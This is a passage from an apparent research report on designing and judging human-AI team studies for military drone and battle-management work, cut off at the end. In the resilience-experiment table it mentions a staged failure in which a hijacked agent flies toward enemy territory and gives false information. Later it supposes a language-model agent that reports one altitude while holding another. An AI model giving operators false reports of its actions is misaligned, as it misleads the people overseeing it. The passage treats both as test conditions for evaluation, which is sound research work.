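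### When displays, links or the agent fail

A crew that does well on a routine mission may perform badly when something breaks. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues analysed two experiments in which the researchers made parts of the system fail mid-mission. A trained researcher now acted as the pilot, imitating the earlier agent so that the agent's failures would happen on schedule. In the first experiment, 22 crews flew ten missions, and in the second, 30 crews flew five.

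| What broke | What happened | How the crew could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The pilot could not see height or speed for seven minutes | Another member read out the figures |
| Agent | The pilot flew on before the photographer had finished | Someone noticed and sent the drone back |
| Link | The photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot | The navigator passed them on |
| Power | Screens went dark one after another | Members shared information before losing the next screen |
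| Security | A hijacked agent flew towards enemy territory and gave false information | Someone warned the intelligence staff |

In the first experiment, crews got better at overcoming display failures as the missions went on, but worse at overcoming the agent's failures. This may be because the agent's failures got harder, rather than because crews grew complacent. In the last three missions, the agent failure was always the pilot misreading a message, while earlier missions mixed three kinds of agent failure. Most crews did badly against the hijacked agent.

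#### Measuring the recovery

The simplest measure is whether the crew photographed the target affected by the failure. Grimm and colleagues also subtracted the target-handling score during the failure from the score on the next target. One crew went from 622 to 935, a recovery of 313 points. Another went from 938 to 974, a recovery of only 36, because the failure had barely affected it. A crew that handled both targets badly would also get a low number, so researchers need to report the score during the failure alongside the difference.

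Their most elaborate measure timed how the whole system reorganised. Every second, the simulator recorded 39 signals, such as who was sending messages, which controls people were using and whether the drone was climbing. The researchers then calculated how varied the combinations of signals had been over the previous two minutes:

$$\text{variety} = -\sum_n p_n \log_2 p_n$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the two minutes that the system spent in combination $n$. The variety is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the system divides its time equally between four combinations. The researchers recorded when variety first became unusually high after a failure, when it peaked and when it settled.

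Variety rose during failures, most of all when the agent failed, but it rose about as much in weak crews as in strong ones. After agent failures in the first experiment, crews whose drone activity reorganised sooner handled the affected target better, with correlations of about −0.3, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in performance. But the researchers tested 192 correlations in that experiment, and of the 32 that passed the usual test of significance, 13 linked a slower response to better performance.

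Their definition of "unusually high" also came from the failure period itself, so every failure would yield all three times, including a response time for a crew that never noticed the failure. A study team will learn more from the time of the first message about the problem, which anyone can check in the log.

#### Training crews to recover

Johnson and colleagues used the second experiment to compare three kinds of training, with ten crews in each group. In one group, the supposed agent passed on and requested information early during a single practice mission, so that its crewmates might pick up the habit. In another, the researchers warned the crews that the agent was imperfect and encouraged them to keep trying when it failed. The remaining crews had standard training.

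The crews that had practised with the well-timed partner later had higher anticipation ratios, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. The researchers had designed this training mainly to help with display failures, so it helped more broadly than they had planned. The warnings kept crews' trust steadier after failures but did not improve performance over standard training, so practising with a well-timed partner may do more for a crew than warning it about a poor one.

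### AI advisers in a rescue team

In DARPA's Minecraft rescue task, software advises three people. A medic treats victims, an engineer clears obstacles and a transporter moves the victims. The task was part of DARPA's ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams). *TRIBE* (2026), a study that predicts team scores from what members say, describes the procedure. After hands-on training, each team did two 17-minute trials, each starting with two minutes of planning. Several universities built competing advisers, and each team had one adviser or none.

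An adviser has to work out what people know before it can help them. *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* tested this ability separately by having agents infer what each player had learned in training and predict which type of victim the player would rescue next. The researchers compared the agents' answers with the truth, with one another and with human observers' answers. A test like this can show whether an adviser gives poor advice because it has misread the team.

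The main result in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* is that advice helped when it gave objective information to the right person at the right time, but messages meant only to motivate people made the team perform worse. The advisers decided when to speak, so these messages may look more harmful than they were if the advisers mostly encouraged teams that were already struggling. Still, the messages could have done some harm, because they took time to read and players had only fifteen minutes to find victims.

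According to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), the programme produced data from 1,160 games, the largest public collection on human-AI teams. Most team studies are small because every member has to be free at the same time. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) describes a way to rehearse such a study with language-model agents playing all three rescuers. This could help researchers find a badly designed scenario before volunteers arrive, but it can't show how the volunteers will behave.

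### Agents that speak ordinary language

People who worked with the drone-crew agent had to follow a template when writing to it, because an abbreviation or a vague phrase could confuse it or even make it malfunction. Language models have largely solved this problem.

The Australian Department of Defence's *The training force of the future* describes a 2026 example from the training of air battle managers, who direct military aircraft from a control room. Defence scientists worked with Macquarie University and the simulation company PLEXSYS to put language-model agents into a command-and-control trainer. They watched experienced operators at work, then refined the agents to communicate and make decisions like members of high-performing teams. Participants could not tell the agents from human role players. The department extended the work with a contract worth more than $3 million.

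This could let trainees practise much more often, since they would not need a room full of role players. But passing for a person tests how well the agents converse, and the announcement doesn't report whether trainees who practised with them became better at the job or whether the agents passed on information at the right time.

In the experiment with the supposed computer pilot, crews planned less when they thought they were working with software, even though the pilots were people speaking ordinary English. This is a reason to check for the same effect with AI agents. Fluent speech will not remove the effect if operators know that their partner is an AI agent, as they would in service. A study cannot measure it if participants think the agent is a person.

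Fluency can also hide misunderstandings. When the older agent failed to understand a message, it sometimes kept asking the same question, which warned the crew that something was wrong. A language model may reply "holding at 2,000 feet" and then hold at 3,000, and its crewmates would have no reason to doubt it until they checked its altitude. Researchers should use the simulator's log to compare what the agent says with what it does.

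An agent modelled on excellent operators may also be too good a practice partner. Trainees might pick up its habits, as Johnson's crews seem to have done, or come to expect information without asking for it. The study team can test for this by giving them a quieter partner in a later session.

### A procedure for testing a team

Suppose the airport team consists of an operator, a duty officer and a speaking agent that reports what the drones detect. The researchers should log every message with its sender, recipient, text, and the times when it was sent and read. Reading times matter because crews with shorter delays scored higher when Cooke's group compared typed messages with speech. People took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message, and the airport intruder would fly 105 metres in that time.

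Next, two people who don't know which version of the agent each team had should sort a sample of messages into information offered, requests, repeated requests and answers. Classifying messages this way is more reliable than rating teamwork as a whole. In the drone-crew study, agreement between raters was 0.77 for classifying messages and 0.36 for rating teamwork, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model could sort the remaining messages if the researchers check it against the sample.

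More messages don't always mean better teamwork, so the researchers also need to know whether information arrived in time. Cooke's group calculates a coordination score for each target:

$$\kappa = \frac{F - I}{F - N}$$

Here $I$ is the time when the navigator gives the information, $N$ is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and $F$ is when the photographer reports a good picture. If these happen at 0, 60 and 100 seconds, the score is 100 divided by 40, or 2.5. If the information arrives at 80 seconds, after the negotiation, the score is 0.5. A score below 1 means the crew had to start negotiating without the information. At the airport, $I$ could be the duty officer's identification of an aircraft, $N$ the operator's order to the drones and $F$ the report that they have stopped it.

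The researchers then stage a breakdown that the team can repair by communicating, such as cutting the agent's link to the duty officer but not its link to the operator. They should try it on a few people first to check that the breakdown is noticeable. In one of the drone-crew experiments, crews mostly did not notice the staged communication failures because they were used to waiting for typed replies, so the experiment gave no usable measure of how they responded.

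For each team, the researchers record when the breakdown began, when somebody first mentioned it or acted on it, and when the team was working normally again. They should decide beforehand what "normally" means, for example that the duty officer is again receiving every report within ten seconds. If the link fails at second 20, the operator mentions it at second 45 and reports flow again at second 70, the team took 25 seconds to notice the problem and another 25 to fix it. A clearer warning on the screen could shorten the first delay, and practice in passing messages through a colleague could shorten the second.

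As with takeovers, the researchers should report how many teams recovered before giving an average recovery time. They should also count messages sent during the breakdown separately from those sent during normal running. A duty officer who has lost the agent's reports has to ask for them, so a burst of questions at that moment is a sign of good teamwork.

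## Comparing the team with its members and reading the result

Suppose the airport team, with a trained operator, stops the intruder in 75% of runs. That is 11 points better than people steering every drone, who stopped it in 64% of runs, but about five points worse than the agents flying alone, which stopped it in about 80%. A study that reports only one of these comparisons can make the operator look valuable or useless.

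### Three scores on the same scenarios

Researchers need separate scores for the people alone, the agents alone and the team. All three should face the same scenarios, down to the intruder's starting position and the moments when the radar fails. Researchers can run the saved agents through every scenario the participants faced, and a thousand more.

The score for people alone depends on the equipment they use. Steering five drones by mouse is a weak baseline if the airport would otherwise rely on guards with cameras and radios. Some jobs, such as steering a hundred robots, are impossible for one person, so the fair comparison is with the crew and equipment that would do the job today.

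A team achieves augmentation if it outperforms people alone, and synergy if it also outperforms the AI system alone. Augmentation may be enough where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as they often do in defence. The AI system's score without the operator is still worth reporting, because it shows how much performance is lost on ordinary runs by including the operator. The operator has to make up for that loss by preventing rarer and worse errors.

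### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had all three scores, and together they supplied 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{team's average} - \text{baseline's average}}{\text{standard deviation between participants}}$$

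On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever member was better alone. The plausible range for that shortfall is 0.07 to 0.39. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, as they did in the simpler airport scenario, the teams would score about 11 points above people alone and four below the better member.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better member |
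|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI system | +0.46 |
| The AI system was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference in results between creating and choosing is statistically reliable. The result depended most on which member was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, in which people saw the AI system's answer before giving their own. On bird pictures, people alone got 81% right, the AI system 73% and the team 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55%, the AI system 73% and the team 69%.

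Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI system. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than guessing, so they had little basis for overruling it. In the harder airport scenario the agents were better than people, so the same pattern would put the team's score below the agents' score. The team still has to be measured to find out whether this happens.

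In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and the AI system in advance. They averaged +0.22, with a plausible range from −0.42 to +0.87. A military role table also divides work in advance, so the pooled experiments provide the least evidence on the arrangement that matters most here.

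Most of the tasks were also unlike military ones. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from fixed options, and the participants included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online. Choosing from fixed options is similar to deciding whether a picture shows a friendly aircraft, but not to supervising five drones that act without needing approval. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how any one team will perform.

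Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if the team beat people alone, so the estimated gain of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs of publication bias in the estimated loss relative to the team's better member.

### What newer studies add

Most of the AI systems in those experiments sorted cases into categories, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the results may not apply to work with current models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same research group, found much the same pattern in a larger collection that includes generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons, teams beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these also had a score for the AI system alone, and in those the team fell 0.35 short of the better member. The rest, more than nine in ten, can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI system alone.

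*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found synergy between people and the language model GPT-4o. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model leaves its partner fewer mistakes to correct.

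Teams can also do better when the members judge separately and a rule combines their answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups did better than either doctors or AI systems because the two made different kinds of mistakes. An airport study could test this by having the operator and the software independently judge whether an aircraft is an intruder.

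Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis to see what chance participants had to learn. The typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

Teams with feedback averaged 0.12 above the better member and teams without it averaged 0.17 below, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger where the AI system explained its answers, with teams averaging 0.30 above the better member with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Berger and colleagues point out that no study had deliberately given feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else about those studies may explain the gap.

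Still, the finding fits what happens when operators train, since explanations are useful to people who have learned when to believe them. Feedback for airport operators should include whether each takeover was necessary, because they can't tell this from a win alone.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Planning an operation is closer to creating something than to choosing between options, so a human-AI team might do it better than either member alone. The US Air Force has tested this with battle managers in a series of two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

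*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first round, in April 2025. US and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated scenario with their usual tools, then a similar but not identical one with prototype software that five teams of developers had written during the event. Changing the scenario kept the battle managers from relying on memory of their earlier answers.

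Later rounds covered other parts of the job, starting in the second with matching available forces to a task, as the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) adds an eyewitness account. In the third round, the software drafted whole plans, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). An event in May 2026 combined the three kinds of tool, and Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who took part.

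| Round | People without the AI tools | With the AI tools | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: which actions are possible | Not published | Team decided in a seventh of the time; software found three times as many valid solutions | Software "on par with human error" |
| July 2025: matching forces to tasks | About 10 minutes per task, by one participant's account | Software answered in under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options | Software about equal to people; one tool about 70% valid |
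| September 2025: drafting plans | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Software took under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool | No invented outputs observed |
| May 2026: all three combined | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one captain's account | Five or six tasks in about the same time | Not published |
| July 2026: recommending actions and drafting plans | Not published | Not published | Not published |

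The latest round took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's September announcement, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew. Henley reports that researchers compared runs with and without the companies' software and collected data on the operators' thinking, but the announcement has no performance figures. After the May event, the programme's director said analysis of the data was "ongoing", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

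The tools almost certainly made the battle managers faster. They always worked without the tools first, so practice also helped them in the second phase. But on the power-law learning curve used earlier, a person would need more than 600 repetitions to become seven times faster through practice alone.

The size of the speed advantage is less clear, because the reported figures seem to measure different things. Officials said the software made recommendations 16 times faster than people in the second round. That would cut ten minutes to about 38 seconds, not the ten seconds also reported. One figure may cover the whole job and another only the software's calculation.

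The largest gap in the published results is the quality of the team's decisions. Most of the figures compare the software's output with people's, and the team figures are about speed. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be wrong. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to check them all, so the quality of the team's decisions depends on whether the tool ranks the good ones first and whether people notice when it doesn't. The Air Force has not published how many bad recommendations the battle managers accepted.

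The 49-point gap in the third round compares the best tool from seven teams, which scored 97%, with typical performance by people. If seven equally good tools each had a true rate of 80% and judges checked 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 91% through luck alone. Luck of that kind can't explain a 49-point gap, but a typical tool probably scored lower than 97%.

The public accounts also leave out how many crews took part, how much they differed, and whether the people who judged the plans knew which came from software. Some conditions were artificial. In the third round, staff added bad weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. In the second, developers sat beside the battle managers and improved the tools between runs, and in the latest round they saw performance figures for each trial. This is a sensible way to build software, and the participants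 were serving battle managers, whom many laboratory studies can't recruit. Testing the software, however, requires a further round in which it is frozen, the scenarios are new and the crews did not help to build it.

### How many people and how many runs

A study that is too small can miss a useful gain or report one that isn't there. Suppose researchers want to detect a 10-point difference between two separate groups, one steering the drones and the other correcting agents. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. With a spread of 17 points between people, the number needed in each group is

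$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 17^2}{10^2} \approx 46$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference to five points quadruples the number of people needed, to about 182 in each group.

With only ten people per group, the study would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the 10-point gain, and the observed difference would have to reach about 16 points to be statistically significant. Gains reported in small studies therefore tend to be larger than the true gains.

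If each person does both jobs in balanced order, their general skill cancels out of the comparison. When scores on the two jobs have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs about 25 people, compared with 92 in total for two separate groups. Comparing the team with the agents alone also takes about 25 people, because a thousand runs are enough to estimate the agents' score to within a point or two.

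More runs per person help less than more people. At a success rate of 62%, chance alone puts an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

or nine points, on each person's score over 30 runs. The rest of the 17-point spread reflects real differences between people, which no number of runs removes. Quadrupling the runs to 120 would cut the chance error to between four and five points but would reduce the group size only from 46 to 37.

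The estimated group size depends heavily on the spread. In the harder airport scenario the spread was seven points, which is about what chance alone would produce over 40 runs each. With that spread, the same formula would give a group size of eight. Researchers should measure the spread in a pilot with the kind of people who will take part, and should use the larger figure if they have two.

Chance also distorts the comparison with the better member. Suppose people and agents would both average 70% in the long run, and the researchers know the agents' score almost exactly but have only 12 people. If those 12 happen to score above 70%, the researchers will call people the better member and use that score as the baseline. Averaged over many such studies, the baseline would be about two points too high. Reporting the team's difference from people and its difference from the agents separately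 avoids the problem.

### Choosing the participants

Many studies use students because serving operators are scarce. Students are good enough for some purposes. For example, if one display hides the drone that needs help and another shows it clearly, a test with students will probably reveal the difference as well as a test with soldiers would.

Students are a worse guide to how much an AI system adds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* collects studies of generative AI at work in which the least experienced workers gained the most, including improvements of about 30% for new customer-support staff. If the same is true of drone operators, a study of students will overstate how much the agents would help an experienced crew. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but their experiments differed in so many other ways that they could easily have missed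 a modest effect.

Researchers can therefore save serving operators for the most important comparison. If only 12 are available and each does both jobs, the study can reliably detect a difference of about 15 points but not 10. The study is still worth running if the researchers report the uncertainty and don't treat "no significant difference" as proof that the agents made no difference.

### How results mislead

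When students stand in for service members in a study, participants with more experience may gain less from the agents. Researchers can check for this by plotting each person's gain against their hours of flying, gaming or operating drones. If the slope is downward, the sample's average gain will not carry over to a more experienced crew.

Keeping only successful runs leaves fewer runs in the analysis than were flown. If 30 people each flew 40 runs, the analysis should contain 1,200, and a report that analyses only 900 should explain what happened to the other 300. Runs that ended in a crash, a software fault or an operator giving up are the most likely to be left out, and the team often failed in them.

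An easy scenario pushes every score towards 100%. When the agents win 98% of runs alone, the best operator can add only two percentage points, and a bad one will rarely have an opportunity to lower the score. If the people, the agents and the team all score above 95%, the scenario was too easy to reveal differences between them.

If the opponent never adapts, like the intruder in the simpler airport scenario, people and agents can learn a routine that works only against that opponent. Their scores will rise over the runs and then drop when they face a new opponent, so the study should save an unfamiliar one for the end. A person playing the intruder to win is a harder test than a scripted one.

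An average success rate can also hide rare disasters. Suppose the agents alone stop 80% of intruders but bring down a friendly aircraft once in 500 runs, while the team stops 78% and makes that mistake once in 5,000 runs. The agents have the higher success rate, but Vaccaro and colleagues recommend weighting errors by their severity. If bringing down a friendly aircraft counts as much as missing 100 intruders, the average penalty per run is 0.40 for the agents (0.20 for missed intruders plus 0.20 for friendly aircraft) and 0.24 for the team (0.22 plus 0.02).

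Ordinary runs will seldom be enough to measure the rate of rare disasters. After 1,500 runs without a disaster, the true rate could still plausibly be one in 500. A study that reports no disasters should therefore give the number of runs.

When a study uses many measures, some may look good by luck. If it tests 20 unrelated measures and the agents have no effect at all, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. A measure that appears in the method but not in the results is a sign that the researchers reported selectively. If they registered a plan beforehand, comparing it with the published paper will show which measures they dropped.

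Counting runs as if they were people makes a result look too precise. If 30 people complete 30 runs each, treating all 900 runs as independent gives a margin of error about half the correct size. A sign of this mistake is a statistical test based on hundreds of observations in a study with 30 participants.

### A checklist for judging a study

A study with a few of these warning signs can still support a narrower claim. For example, a study without a score for the agents alone may show that a new tool saves time compared with current practice.

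| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What could the person decide, and what could the agents do without asking? | The report mentions a "human in the loop" but no list of decisions |
| Are there scores for people alone, agents alone and the team on the same scenarios? | Only the gain over people appears |
| Does "people alone" match how people do the job now? | People had to work with unusually poor tools |
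| Did everyone practise until they stopped improving? | Practice lasted a fixed few minutes, and no learning curves appear |
| Did the order of conditions vary? | Everyone worked without the AI system first |
| Who took part, and how many dropped out? | Students, or people who helped to build the system |
| Did the agents and the software stay the same throughout? | Developers made changes between runs |
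| Did the opponent vary or adapt? | The same attack in every run |
| Did the agents make mistakes, and how many did people catch? | Only a questionnaire about trust |
| Who judged the quality of decisions? | The judges knew which ones came from the AI system |
| Does the analysis include every run? | Run counts that don't add up |
| Do the results show the spread and the worst runs? | Averages only, or "up to" figures |
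| Did the researchers choose the main measure in advance? | Many measures, with only the favourable ones reported |
| Is the sample large enough for the claim? | A large gain from a handful of people, or runs counted as people |

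## Moving from simulation to field trials

A simulator study can balance the order of the tasks, freeze the agents, and score the people, the agents and the team on the same scenarios. Its results still describe dots on a map, while a real airport has wind, tired staff and intruders who don't follow a script. Field trials are slow and expensive, so researchers should use them to check the results that are most likely to change in the field.

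### Which results carry over

People who study driving simulators distinguish relative from absolute validity. A simulator has relative validity if it ranks the options in the same order as the real task does, and absolute validity if it also gives the same numbers. In a 1982 study, G. J. Blaauw had people drive both a fixed simulator and an instrumented car. Their speed control was much the same in both. Their steering differed, but it varied across conditions in the same way.

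In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and colleagues timed drivers taking back control from an automated car, in a simulator and on public roads. The times in the two settings correlated strongly. But the handovers were not urgent, so the study provides little evidence about emergencies.

Both studies looked at one driver and one vehicle. If human-AI teams behave the same way, comparisons between designs will usually hold in the field, though exact numbers usually won't. Suppose operators in simulation respond to a straying drone in six seconds with one display and nine with another. In the field they might take ten and fourteen, but the first display would still be the better choice.

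A fan-out estimate is less robust because it depends on the times themselves. In the earlier example, the fan-out would fall from seven to four if wind cut the neglect time from 120 seconds to 90 and radio delays increased the interaction time from 20 to 30.

### What changes outside the simulator

A mistake in the field can kill somebody, which may change how readily an operator overrules an agent, in a direction that is hard to predict. The Vincennes crew overrode a system that was right, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait trusted one that was wrong. The share of agents' errors that operators correct in a simulator is therefore a weak predictor of the share they will correct in the field. Their ability to tell a good proposal from a bad one probably carries over better, since it depends more on what the screen shows.

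Participants in the airport study worked for 30 to 40 minutes, but a guard's shift lasts for hours, and fatigue makes errors easier to miss. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for rare double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within the first half hour. Short sessions therefore probably overestimate how often guards would notice errors on duty. Researchers can reduce this problem in the simulator by staging the failure at the end of a full shift.

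Suppose the radio link adds two seconds in each direction. The operator sees where a drone was two seconds ago, and the drone receives each command two seconds after the click. In those four seconds the intruder flies 40 metres, and a defender can stop it only from within 10 metres. The delay hurts an operator who steers every drone much more than one who corrects agents, so the advantage of correcting agents should remain and may grow. If jamming cuts the link completely, the outcome depends on the role table's column for what happens when nobody answers.

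The US Army tests this kind of problem in its Project Convergence exercises. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* describes the largest so far, held in July 2026 with troops from the United States and four allied countries. A Shadow drone kept its connection while the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies. Col. Jim Howard, who heads the British Army's trials group, said that heavy jamming helped commanders find the limits of new systems and find ways to work without reliable communications.

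**Equipment faults.** Simulated sensor errors are often brief and independent of each other. Real ones can last for minutes and affect every drone at once, for example when low sun blinds five identical cameras. Operators who learned in a simulator when to trust the agents may then trust them in the wrong cases, even though they still know the interface well. In the Mojave, where the temperature reached 50.5°C, lithium-ion batteries in drones and other robots performed poorly. If a battery that should last 30 minutes lasts 20, each drone returns 50% more often, and someone has to handle the extra returns.

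**Opponents.** Brig. Karen Peek, a British brigade commander at the exercise, said that a trained opposing force free to act as it liked was more demanding than a scripted simulation. Success rates from simulation are the figures least likely to hold up against such a force, especially for agents that trained against a fixed opponent. The airport team's decoy test showed that agents can do very badly against a trick they have never met.

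Project Convergence is more useful for finding such problems than for measuring them. The troops tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit in ten days, so it would be hard to say how much any one contributed to a result.

### AI agents on a real fighter

An agent that has only flown in simulation may behave differently in a real aircraft. The best-known test of this used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that software can fly it. In DARPA's simulated AlphaDogfight contest of 2020, the winning agent knew exactly where its opponent was and could make head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid. Agents from the follow-on programme first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, reported no major problems but some expected differences from the simulation results.

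The testers built up from defensive manoeuvres, and by September 2023 the X-62A had flown mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA did not say which side won. Over 21 flights the developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so an operator who had learned the agent's behaviour on the first flight would have been working with a different agent by the last.

The safety pilots on board could switch the agents off but never had to during the dogfights. Even if they had not needed to on any of the 21 flights, the true rate of needing to switch the agents off could plausibly be as high as one flight in eight. The flights show that agents trained largely in simulation can fly a real fighter safely under supervision, but not how well a pilot with other work to do would notice an agent's mistake.

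A study team can treat the move to hardware like an update to the agent, and retrain operators on the cases where the simulated drone succeeds and the real one fails, or the reverse.

### Five steps to the field

Each step in the table below adds something the previous one lacked. The standards are examples for the airport team, and a study team should set its own standards before it starts.

| Step | What the team must show before going on | What sends it back |
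|---|---|---|
| Simulated operators | The operator is busy less than 70% of the time, even if interactions take longer than expected | A small change in the assumed times overloads the operator: use fewer agents |
| Real operators, simple simulation | The team beats people alone, and operators catch an agreed share of staged errors | Operators miss errors that were visible in time: change the display, the training or the role table |
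| Detailed simulator | Operators still catch that share at the end of a shift, with radio calls to answer and the link failing | Operators drop tasks: return to the first step with the new times |
| Real aircraft, some simulated elements | Results fall within the range that the simulator predicted, and the command to stop works every time | Agents behave in ways the simulator never produced: correct the simulator and repeat the third step |
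| Large exercise | Units that did not help to build the system can use it against an opponent who is free to adapt | The team needs its developers beside it, or makes a new kind of error |

Engineers usually add two tests between the detailed simulator and the first flight. In software-in-the-loop testing, the agent's actual program flies a simulated aircraft. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the program runs on the aircraft's own computers, which receive simulated sensor signals.

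The fourth step keeps the most dangerous elements simulated. At the airport, the defending drones could be real while the intruder exists only in software, so that no real aircraft comes within ten metres of another. Each drone also needs a way to end its flight that doesn't depend on the agent or the operator's screen.

Live trials are few, so the team should write down the simulator's prediction beforehand. If the simulator predicts that operators will catch 60% of staged errors, anything from 8 to 16 catches in 20 live trials would be consistent with that. Five catches would mean the simulator is missing something important, which more live trials would not fix.

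### The CCA programme in December 2026

The US Air Force's first Collaborative Combat Aircraft are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Its Experimental Operations Unit (EOU), at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, works out how crews will use them. The programme has mixed the five steps instead of finishing each in turn. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who warned that pilots could be overwhelmed by data, wants "all of the trials and the errors in the virtual space" before people are at risk, Trevithick reports. He said this in December 2026, when operators had already been flying the real aircraft for months.

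Pilots first practised with a stand-in drone. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot used a tablet in October 2025 to command an MQ-20, an existing General Atomics drone. General Atomics announced a similar test with an F-35 in May 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. Using a stand-in lets engineers try the cockpit controls early, but pilots who get used to how it behaves may have to unlearn some of what they learned.

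The EOU's first hands-on exercise was at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with the YFQ-44A. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports that the unit's members did tasks that included pre-flight checks, starting the take-off and giving the aircraft tasks in flight. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the unit's commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, stresses that no engineer or test pilot controlled the aircraft. The exercise therefore shows that ordinary operators can run the aircraft.

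A second exercise, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, took the aircraft outside the usual test environment. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the Air Force's independent operational testers observed it. Their commander said exercises like this let them collect data for fielding decisions much earlier than usual. The public accounts of the Edwards and Creech exercises give no figures for workload, response times or missed errors, though the testers may have them.

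Crewed fighters then joined the flights. D'Urso (2026), in *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35*, describes one of these flights as preparation for later controlling the drones from the cockpit. The fighter crews were not yet directing the drones, so the flights could test whether the aircraft can safely share the air but not how pilots divide their attention.

Early in October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A for the first time. The pilot gave high-level orders and the drone's software carried them out, including simulated combat tasks. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, also reports that Anduril had first done software- and hardware-in-the-loop testing, which was a sensible way to prepare. The flight shows that a pilot's orders can reach the aircraft and produce the intended behaviour. It involved only one pilot and one drone,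 so it doesn't show how many drones a pilot could direct.

In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that software from the company Shield AI had flown several CCAs together for the first time. If agents can coordinate with each other, a pilot may be able to direct them as a group. As with the OFFSET swarm, the number of groups would then matter more than the number of aircraft.

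#### Emerald Flag

The first large exercise for the CCAs is Emerald Flag, which the Air Force's 96th Test Wing runs in Florida. In *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, Trevithick and Altman (2026) report that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles there from Creech. As of 3 December there were no results from the exercise.

Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the EOU's director of operations, said in September that the exercise would be the first to use CCAs in a combined operation with both older and newer fighters. He called it small, and expected it to help build trust and answer technical questions, such as whether the radio and the buttons work. The team can check a button in a few flights, but to learn whether pilots trust the aircraft when they should, it would have to record each time a pilot accepted or overruled the software, and whether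 the software was right.

An aircraft of this type flew in a large exercise before Emerald Flag. Boeing's MQ-28, which was first developed for Australia and is not part of the CCA programme, flew with an F-15EX during Valiant Shield in the Pacific (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*).

#### Fielding early or waiting

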